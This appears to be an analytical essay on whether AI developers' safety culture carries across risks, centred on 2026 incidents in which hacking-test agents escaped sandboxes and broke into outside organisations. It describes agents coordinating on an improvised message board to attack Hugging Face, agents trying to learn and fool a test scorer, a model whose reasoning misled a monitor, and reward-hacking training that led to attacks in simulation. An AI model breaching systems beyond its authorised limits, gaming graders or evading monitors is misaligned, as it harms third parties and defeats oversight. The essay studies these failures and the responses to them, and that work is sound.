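The most serious rival explanation is that Anthropic loses little business by discouraging dependence on its chatbot. It had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, and its five largest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). These customers use Claude for work such as coding, research and analysis. A company that earns its money this way gains little when a lonely person talks to its chatbot all night, and a public scandal could frighten off a bank or a hospital. xAI's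 founder, by contrast, was pressing his staff to increase the time people spent with Grok.

Business customers may also explain where the protection is weaker. Cloud providers handled 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Companies that buy Claude through them usually want to give the model their own instructions, and Claude does much worse in long conversations about self-harm without claude.ai's instructions.

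Anthropic was testing for flattery in 2022, when it had no public product and no large clients to reassure, so customers can't explain the timing of that work. A more likely reason is the company's early interest in how models might mislead people. Commercial incentives may since have made the work easier to continue, but they made it harder to protect privacy because the data was valuable.

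## Safety tests in 2026 that reached outside systems

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems, mostly while the companies were testing how well their models could hack. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Cyberattacks are among the severe risks that safety frameworks cover, so we can ask whether work on such a risk also led the companies to take ordinary care, which here means isolating the tests, supervising contractors, noticing intrusions and telling the victims. The Texas City case concerned carry-over in the opposite direction, and there BP's success with personal safety did little for process safety.

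These four companies had the highest grades for safety frameworks in the July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, so a good framework evidently doesn't guarantee well-run tests. But the incidents don't show that the four are more careless than their competitors, because a company that never tests its models for hacking can't have this kind of accident.

Developers usually run the tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They also switch off some of the safeguards that customers get, as they do in tests of biological weapons risk, so outsiders depend mainly on the isolation to protect them.

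| Developer | Systems entered | When | Stated cause | When the developer found out | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and several accounts on other services | 9–13 July | Agents got past the isolation through unknown software flaws | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | A misunderstanding with a contractor left internet access open | 23–24 July | 30 July |
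| Anthropic | Outside systems in a fourth incident | January | The same contractor's test had internet access by mistake | August | After August |
| Meta | One unnamed company | Unclear | A contractor's configuration error | Unclear | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | September |

### Three warnings at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, grew out of a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff on call traced an alarm from a monitoring tool to agents in a hacking test, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service,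 and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. Staff repaired the service and restarted the tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage were not aware of the message board or its significance. They had the service's flaws repaired, but the agents soon found others. BP made a similar mistake with the earlier incidents at the Texas City drum. At both companies, somebody noticed the small events, but nobody with enough authority connected them.

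According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents meant to work separately used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories.

Better quality control of the test itself might have helped. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had acknowledged that some may be impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among those 198. It can be hard to tell whether a hacking task is impossible, but a company can at least watch agents more closely when they keep trying after repeated failures.

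Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its data had been affected. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure set off the alarm that led the company to discover what had happened. So OpenAI's monitoring detected a threat to the company before it detected the harm to others.

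OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour during many training runs and most internal coding, but not during these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the current version of the monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but staff improved the system using what they learned from this incident, so it ought to do well when tested on the same incident.

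The account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three outside investigators, explains that their investigation did not cover the company's safeguards, internal investigation or planned remedies. OpenAI is unlikely to have invented such an unflattering account, but there may have been other warnings that it hasn't described.

### One contractor and three companies

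The accidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all happened in tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and says neither knew about it until July. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database because the company shared a name with the test's fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. In the third, an internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real.

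A version of Meta's Muse Spark model broke into another company and changed its internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Fortune (2026) reports that Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026).

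The shared contractor makes it harder to use these incidents as evidence about each company's culture. If Irregular made similar mistakes for all three companies, the incidents are closer to one failure than three. But each company was responsible for checking a test that used its own model. Anthropic accepts that verifying the isolation beforehand, or monitoring the tests as they ran, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

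Anthropic was already running a company-wide security drive when some of these incidents happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the drive began in early April, more than three months before the company discovered the break-ins. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Staff reduced access to customer data and to model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

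The drive missed tests, especially those that contractors ran. This was a serious but understandable omission. The staff were protecting Anthropic's systems from attackers, and a contractor's sandbox contained nothing they needed to protect. Anthropic says that a test with only fictional targets may look low-risk. The company had worried about how people might misuse a capable model after release, but it hadn't paid enough attention to what the model might do during the test.

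A test can also affect outside systems when the testers deliberately give the model internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one such test. A company or government that runs this kind of test has to watch the model throughout, because there is no isolation to rely on.

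### Telling the victims

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found evidence linking its agents to the break-in, and told the public the next day. It later updated its announcement to say that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into a small number of accounts on other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic identified its first three incidents by Friday 24 July and contacted the organisations the following Monday. The two it could reach at first had not noticed anything. They would probably never have known whose model had been in their systems, so Anthropic deserves some credit for telling them. But the earliest incident had happened in April, and for about three months the victims did not know to change stolen passwords or check for damage.

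OpenAI took longer to tell the US government about another case. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI found out in August and reported it on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access and at least ten days after learning of it. The company may have needed time to establish what the agent had done, although it had warned Hugging Face while still piecing the evidence together. It had less reason to wait in that case, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was looking for the culprit.

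Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August, after journalists had learned of it from unnamed sources, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) described the company's statement as brief and vague. Meta told the BBC that it was investigating and would publish more once it had established the facts, according to *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026).

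Checking a contractor's network settings and keeping a list of whom to call after a breach are ordinary security practices that don't require expertise in dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic acted fairly quickly once they understood what had happened to Hugging Face and the three organisations, but they were much worse at finding out that it had happened.

### Pauses and a shelved model

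Both companies then slowed some of their most valuable work. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all use of the main model behind the break-in by 25 July. In August it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and moved staff to security and safety. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI attributed these steps to both the break-in and Astra's capabilities, so we can't tell how much it would have done because of the break-in alone.

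A second pause came in September. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. If so, OpenAI went beyond fixing the sandbox and treated bad conduct in a test as a reason not to release a model.

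Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It restarted them after adding a classifier that blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of it was still paused at the end of August. Outside testers who use its unreleased models with fewer safeguards must now commit to practices that include verifying a sandbox before every test and confirming that each task is possible.

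These measures were disruptive, which is some evidence that the companies took the incidents seriously. They are also evidence that neither company had done enough beforehand, since an instruction to check that the internet is disconnected is far less disruptive than halting training for several weeks.

### Whether the lessons spread beyond hacking

The companies had safeguarded customers' use of their models more carefully than their own use. OpenAI's tests ran without the safety classifiers and automatic reviews that its products have. Anthropic had a similar gap in biological risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's classifiers against biological weapons did not cover these contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. So even within severe risk, a safeguard that Anthropic considered essential for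 customers did not automatically extend to people working for the company.

Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring to most of its internal use of agents. OpenAI now also reviews models before employees use them, and aims to monitor every task in which a model has tools. These changes apply to much more than hacking tests. A monitor that looks for sabotage or deception can work on an agent writing ordinary software.

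OpenAI has also changed its default response to the most severe alerts. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should now pause the activity. In June, the staff on call traced an alarm to the test but let the test continue. The new rule resembles Kroll and colleagues' recommendation to agree beforehand to treat a concern as decisive. The same rule could apply to a chatbot that starts encouraging delusions, but OpenAI's examples of triggers all involve agents that evade controls or coordinate without permission.

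Earlier lessons about ordinary harm don't seem to have reached the people running the hacking tests. After withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users in 2025, OpenAI promised to act on testers' misgivings even when the measurements looked good. A year later, employees saw agents behaving strangely, but the tests continued. The promise was about launches, so the staff who handled security alarms may not have thought it applied to them.

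Anthropic had a similar problem with people dismissing alarms. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

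Those flaws may be a common cause of several risks. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside systems. It was also willing to give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several released models misbehaved less in the hacking simulations. Anthropic ran the experiment on its own models and simulated the victims, so the experiment doesn't establish what caused the real incidents. But it suggests that careful work on training tasks could reduce more than one severe risk at once. Such work might also help with flattery, since OpenAI's GPT-4o update also went wrong because training rewarded the wrong thing.

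### Credit for finding and publishing the failures

In defense of OpenAI and Anthropic, we know about many of these failures because the companies investigated and published them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs to find incidents that the first victims it contacted had missed. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and released the full record of the Mythos 5 incident. OpenAI described in detail the warnings it had ignored, although this gave useful material to its critics and opponents in court. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena that week. If outsiders punish only the companies that publish their failures, other companies will learn to search less thoroughly for theirs.

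But the companies rarely started looking unprompted. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew of its part in it, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. US congressman Casar (2026) objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also complained that it had not said whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. Anthropic's own account largely supports his first point, since the company generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

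Publishing quickly also led Anthropic to make a mistake in its own favour. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in a later assessment, and now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue and that its models were reckless. It also found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

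OpenAI kept considerable control over the outside investigation of its break-in. The investigators spent six days at the company, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information from their report. They took no payment and say they noted any important removals by OpenAI. But METR also acknowledges that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators influenced some of its judgement calls. One commenter on the forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation after demanding very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

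Even that limited investigation corrected OpenAI's first account. In July the company had said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions. METR concluded that most of the agents were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Securing the test solutions would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

Anthropic has since given METR broader terms. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. Before METR began work, Anthropic was assembling transcripts to hand over when it discovered the fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

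METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Without such logs, it is unclear whether a company that reports no break-ins ran its tests well or didn't search its transcripts.

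## Why carry-over may be weak, and the replies

The companies whose hacking tests reached outside systems had thought hard about cyberattacks, yet some of them never checked a contractor's network settings. One general reason to expect gaps like this is that skills and habits may be specific to one risk. Another is that reducing one harm may cost a company money, while preparing for another costs very little. Worry about catastrophe may also take attention away from everyday harms. Some safety advocates worry about the opposite, that everyday content rules weaken the work on catastrophe.

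Much of the research on these questions comes from hospitals, sales offices and public opinion surveys. It can show which explanations are plausible, but not how much each one matters at OpenAI or Meta.

### Whether a culture is always for something

Organisational psychologists use "climate" to mean employees' shared impression of what their workplace expects, supports and rewards. Early researchers measured climate in general, asking about things such as autonomy and relations with supervisors. In 1975 Benjamin Schneider argued that these measures were too broad to predict anything in particular, and that researchers should study the climate for something specific, such as safety or customer service (recounted in Schneider, González-Romá and colleagues, *Organizational Climate and Culture*). In 1980 Zohar found that a measure of safety climate was related to how safety inspectors ranked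 organisations' practices.

If climates are specific in this way, carry-over should be weak. Employees learn what their company rewards in each area of work, and an employee rewarded for catching a biosecurity problem learns little from it about how much the company values a teenager's wellbeing. Employees also need different knowledge for each problem. So a company could have an excellent climate for preventing pandemics and a poor one for protecting its users.

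Paul (2021), in *An Integrative Study of Service and Safety Climate and Performance*, a dissertation from 2012, pooled earlier research on teams and other work groups. Safety climate had a corrected correlation of 0.45 with safety performance across 12 studies, and service climate had a correlation of 0.36 with service performance across 11 studies.

These results show that each climate goes with its own kind of performance, but specificity also requires that a safety climate does little to improve service. Paul wanted to know whether the two climates compete, since an employee who hurries to please a customer may skip a precaution. Only one study in the collection had measured both, so the question stayed open. Climates may seem specific partly because of how researchers designed their studies. For decades, researchers studied each climate separately, as *Total Worker Health Leadership and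 Business Strategies Are Related to Safety* points out.

Hospitals are a good place to look for carry-over because they have to protect both patients and staff. *Associations between patient safety culture and workplace safety culture in hospital settings* (Hesgrove, Zebrak and colleagues, 2024) used survey answers from 6,684 employees of 28 American hospitals. It compared 10 measures of how well each hospital protected its staff with 11 measures of how well it protected patients, adjusting for the hospital's size, ownership and teaching status. Of the 110 possible links, 69 were statistically significant. The table shows the average strength of the significant links for some of the staff safety measures. A strength of 0.6 means a hospital one standard deviation above average on the staff measure tended to be 0.6 standard deviations above average on the patient measure.

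| Staff safety measure | Patient safety measures it was linked to, out of 11 | Average strength |
|---|---|---|
| Support from hospital management | 11 | 0.62 |
| Support from supervisors | 11 | 0.62 |
| Reporting problems without bad consequences | 10 | 0.53 |
| Safe lifting and moving of patients | 7 | 0.57 |
| Dealing with verbal aggression from colleagues | 2 | 0.56 |
| Dealing with aggression from patients or visitors | 1 | 0.42 |
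| Policies and training on aggression | 0 | – |

Management support for staff safety was very closely linked to management support for patient safety, with a strength of 0.93. But the same employees rated both in one questionnaire, and someone who likes the hospital's managers may rate them well on everything, which is called a halo effect. The survey also measured opinions rather than injuries, and the hospitals had volunteered. A halo effect probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because it should have raised the ratings on aggression too. Two unusual hospitals distorted the result for policies and training, but Hesgrove and colleagues found that those hospitals did not explain the weak links for the other two measures of aggression.

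Some of the other links have an obvious shared cause. A hospital without proper lifting equipment may injure the nurse and drop the patient.

The hospital results fit a mixed view, in which leaders' support and the freedom to report problems apply to many risks, but protection against a particular danger has to be built separately. OpenAI's work on users in distress looked similar, since the company needed outside clinicians but could add their tests to its existing launch process.

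### What each kind of caution costs

A company that makes its chatbot flatter users less, or discourage them from talking to it all night, may lose some of their time and money every day. Threat models and pathogen tests cost money too, but most customers never notice them. If a less flattering chatbot cut a company's $20 billion in annual sales by 1 percent, the company would lose $200 million a year, which would pay for a great deal of biosecurity testing. If companies are more careful where care is cheaper, a company could sincerely prepare for catastrophe while neglecting lonely users.

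Precautions against severe risk become expensive when the danger gets close, because the company may then have to delay a valuable model. If this argument is right, companies will keep their promises to pause until doing so is about to cost them money. The timing fits, since the four companies with the best safety frameworks weakened or abandoned such promises as their models became more capable. Their worry about falling behind competitors may be a good reason for this, but it is still a worry about cost.

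Research in other workplaces supports the idea that commercial pressure can work against safety. *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources* (Ghezzi, Probst and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,375 employees of 33 organisations. Employees took more risks where the organisation pressed them to produce and fewer where it valued safety. An organisation could do both, and a strong safety climate reduced the effect of production pressure, so managers can partly offset commercial incentives. However, these employees were risking their own safety, and people may respond differently when the danger is to a user they will never meet.

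Restraint may also cost less than companies fear. *Complementary or competing climates?* (2016) examined whether firms that bend the rules to please customers make more money. It covered 16,862 medical sales representatives at 77 subsidiaries of one multinational. Service-oriented subsidiaries were more profitable when they also stressed ethics.

This is encouraging, but the comparison with chatbots may fail because ethical conduct is more likely to be profitable when customers can tell that a company has treated them badly. A business that buys medical products may find out that a salesman misled it and switch suppliers, but someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery may never discover the harm, or may blame something else.

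The incentive argument explains a lot of what the companies do, including how slowly xAI restricted a popular image editor. But it doesn't explain why they still take some precautions against severe risk now that these are no longer cheap. Anthropic gave up a military contract over its limits on use, and OpenAI accepted the extra cost of its new monitoring.

### Whether good conduct excuses bad conduct

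Moral licensing is the idea in psychology that doing something good makes people feel freer to do something questionable. People want to see themselves as decent, the argument goes, and a recent good deed secures that self-image for a while. An executive who has just approved an expensive programme to prevent engineered pandemics might feel entitled to be less careful about users' privacy.

In a typical moral licensing experiment, some participants do or recall something good, and the researchers check whether they then behave worse than a control group. Psychologists disagree about how large the effect is, and some attempts to repeat the experiments have failed. Even a reliable effect on individuals might not apply to a company. The researcher who tests a model for biological risks usually isn't the person who decides how long to keep users' conversations, so one of them would have to feel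 licensed by the other's work to be less careful.

If moral licensing were strong among AI companies, those that took more care over severe risks would take less care over present-day harms. In the *AI Safety Index*, companies with better grades on severe risks tend to have better grades on current harms too. Meta looks like an exception, since its safety framework improved while its grade for current harms fell. But Meta had problems with children's safety long before it improved the framework, and pressure to keep users engaged would explain those problems as well as moral licensing would. A record of an executive citing the company's good work on one risk as a reason to accept another would be better evidence of licensing.

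Outsiders could also grant the licence. Regulators and journalists might examine a company less closely because it has a reputation for caution, which would let it get away with more. This seems at least as plausible as a change in executives' self-image. But Anthropic's reputation hasn't protected it completely, since the reviewers who gave it the best grades also criticised its military work.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

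In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The essay *Big bang, low bar* quotes it as an example of a common complaint. Critics say that people have limited attention, and that the dramatic prospect of human extinction takes too much of it away from bias, misinformation and other harms that are already happening. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, adds that a narrow focus on extinction can persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations.

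*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

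Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it raised their rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for the many hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi then ran a larger experiment with 4,800 people, in which those who had read about existential risk rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

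The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this study and argues that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. That goes further than the experiments support. Each participant read a few short items once, whereas the critics are concerned about years of news coverage. A rating scale is also a poor measure of competition for scarce resources, because someone can give two dangers ten points each.

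Events in 2023, when extinction became a prominent topic, are somewhat better evidence about resources. The US government's executive order on AI that October still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Such groups might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction, but there is no sign that their funding collapsed. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November did favour severe risks, devoting three of its four roundtables on risk to them. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better places to deal with current harms.

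Kasirzadeh's own data also suggest that researchers have not been badly distracted. She and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small share dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk. Extinction may therefore dominate speeches and newspaper articles but not research. But peer-reviewed papers leave out much of what AI companies do internally, and work on severe risk may be more common inside those companies.

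All of this concerns public debate, charities and academic research. Competition for attention could be stronger inside a company, since engineers have limited time and a chief executive can follow only a few problems closely. But the cases offer little evidence that work on severe risks took staff away from ordinary harms. Anthropic took the staff for its 2026 security drive from product development, and the drive also covered privacy. xAI neglected ordinary harms even though it employed almost nobody to work on severe ones.

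### Whether content rules dilute the work on catastrophe

Some people who worry about extinction want companies to separate extinction risk more clearly from content policy. A chatbot may refuse to write an erotic story and refuse to explain how to make a plague, and the company calls both refusals "safety". Many users and employees find the first refusal silly, so they may stop taking the word seriously where mass death is at stake. Safety staff who gain influence by protecting the company from embarrassment may also end up spending their time on that rather than on extinction risk.

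The evidence that carry-over is weak is mostly anecdotal. One complaint is that employees become disillusioned when colleagues make a great fuss over someone getting around the safeguards of a small, weak model. People in the field also disagree about how much the work on different kinds of risk overlaps. Researchers worried about severe risks helped develop training on human preferences, which companies then used to enforce content rules. But the staff who write and enforce those rules are often not the people who work on severe risks.

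The argument is fairly convincing when a rule mainly protects the brand, but it does not apply to every present-day harm. A company that refuses to write a love scene may be avoiding a bad headline, but refusing to make a nude image from a real woman's photograph protects her. Calling both "corporate censorship" repeats the mistake the advocates complain about by using one label for things of very different importance.

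Work on everyday harms may even increase support for work on severe ones. Kasirzadeh thinks visible short-term benefits can help justify long-term investment in preventing catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They cite evidence that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health, and they tested messages on 1,063 people. But people who worry about losing their jobs won't necessarily support biosecurity tests.

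If dilution were a major problem, permissive companies should manage severe risks better than strict ones. xAI had looser rules on sexual content than its competitors, and its work on severe risks was among the weakest. The companies differ in too many other ways for this to settle the question, but it suggests that removing silly refusals would do little to improve a safety framework. Removing them might still be worthwhile for the users' sake.

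### Learning from frequent harms

The first argument for carry-over is that people generally get better at a task when they do it often and find out how it went. A large chatbot company can't practise on real pandemics, but it deals with distressed users and attempted misuse every day. It could use these cases to train its staff, find weaknesses in its procedures and get managers used to acting on warnings.

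Some people say that fixes for today's AI systems will not work on far more capable ones. Kasirzadeh replies by comparing AI with aviation, where simple early inspections developed over decades into strict airworthiness rules as engineers learned from failures. She accepts that AI presents different challenges, but thinks its safety standards could develop gradually too.

There is some evidence that general working conditions affect how safety develops. *Hospital work environments affect the patient safety climate* used 91,225 survey responses that Norwegian researchers collected over three years from 970 hospital units. Patient safety climate was more likely to improve in units where people could report incidents safely and worked well together. Because the researchers followed changes over time, their evidence is somewhat better than a single survey's, although happier staff may still rate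 everything higher. Researchers have also tried to transfer good practice deliberately. *Drawing on the Success of Developing a Safety Culture* (Evripidou, Ani and colleagues, 2023) looked to industry's experience with safety for ways to improve cybersecurity at companies that run industrial equipment.

Ordinary misuse gives AI companies an unusually good test of their safeguards. Far more people want pornography from a chatbot than want help making nerve agents, and they keep finding new ways around its refusals. A company that studies these attempts can find weaknesses before someone exploits them for something worse. It learns most when the same kind of training or classifier protects against both kinds of misuse, as the evidence from mines on shared causes would suggest.

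Staff can also learn the wrong lesson from practice. Companies often correct a content rule or withdraw an update after it fails, and staff who spend years doing this may come to believe that a bad launch can always be reversed. That belief is reasonable for most chatbot updates but very dangerous for a model that can help make a pathogen, particularly if anyone can download it.

Carry-over may also be limited because staff who recognise a danger can lack power over the decision. This happened to experienced staff at Meta, if the allegations about its romantic chatbots are true. Experience with frequent harms is therefore more likely to improve a company's handling of severe risk if managers get used to stopping launches than if only specialists get better at spotting trouble.

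Aviation companies also had a long time to learn, but a new AI capability could make a developer's mistakes serious before the developer has had much practice.

### How much a small failure should count

Another argument for carry-over is that a company that can't solve an easy problem probably can't solve a hard one. This argument is stronger for some failures than for others.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is an 80 percent chance, or odds of 4 to 1, that a company would reliably stop a launch over a severe risk. When a smaller failure becomes public, the outsider can update those odds with Bayes' rule, multiplying them by the chance of such a failure at a reliable company divided by the chance of it at an unreliable one. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the method.

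| Failure | Chance at a reliable company | Chance at an unreliable company | New probability that the company is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior manager waives a failed self-harm test to meet a launch date | 5% | 50% | 29% |
| A chatbot misses subtle signs of crisis because no clinician helped to design it | 30% | 40% | 75% |
| One of several hundred million users gets a harmful reply | 98% | 100% | 80% |

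The waived test is ten times as likely at the unreliable company, so the odds that the company is reliable fall from 4:1 to 0.4:1. Someone willing to ignore that test might well ignore a biosecurity test too. The missing clinician changes the odds much less, because a company can be good at stopping dangerous launches without knowing much about suicide. The single harmful reply barely changes them, since even a very careful company of that size would produce one. That reply may be the worst of the three failures for the person who received it, but the calculation measures only what each failure reveals about severe risk.

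Several small failures can add up if they are independent. If five such failures each had the same effect as the missing clinician, the probability would fall from 80 to about 49 percent. But the outsider learns roughly as much from one bad conversation as from five that all happened because the company had no clinician, so the number of news stories can be misleading.

A clean record is less informative than a bad one. With the figures for the waived test, learning that no manager had waived a test would raise the probability from 80 to 88 percent, while learning that one had would lower it to 29 percent. Outsiders seldom know that nothing happened. If only half of waivers became public, hearing of none would raise the probability to only 84 percent. Injury rates at the chemical plants showed signs of a similar asymmetry.

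How much an outsider's confidence changes depends on their own estimates, and people who already distrust a company will tend to choose figures that confirm their view. It helps to ask what a reliable company would have done in the same position. Most reliable companies would probably have employed more than two or three safety staff, so xAI's staffing should lower confidence a lot. OpenAI's decision to release the flattering version of GPT-4o is harder to judge, because a reliable company might also have trusted good test results over a few testers' vague misgivings. But OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, so an outsider who had become moderately less confident after the GPT-4o episode would have been right to do so.
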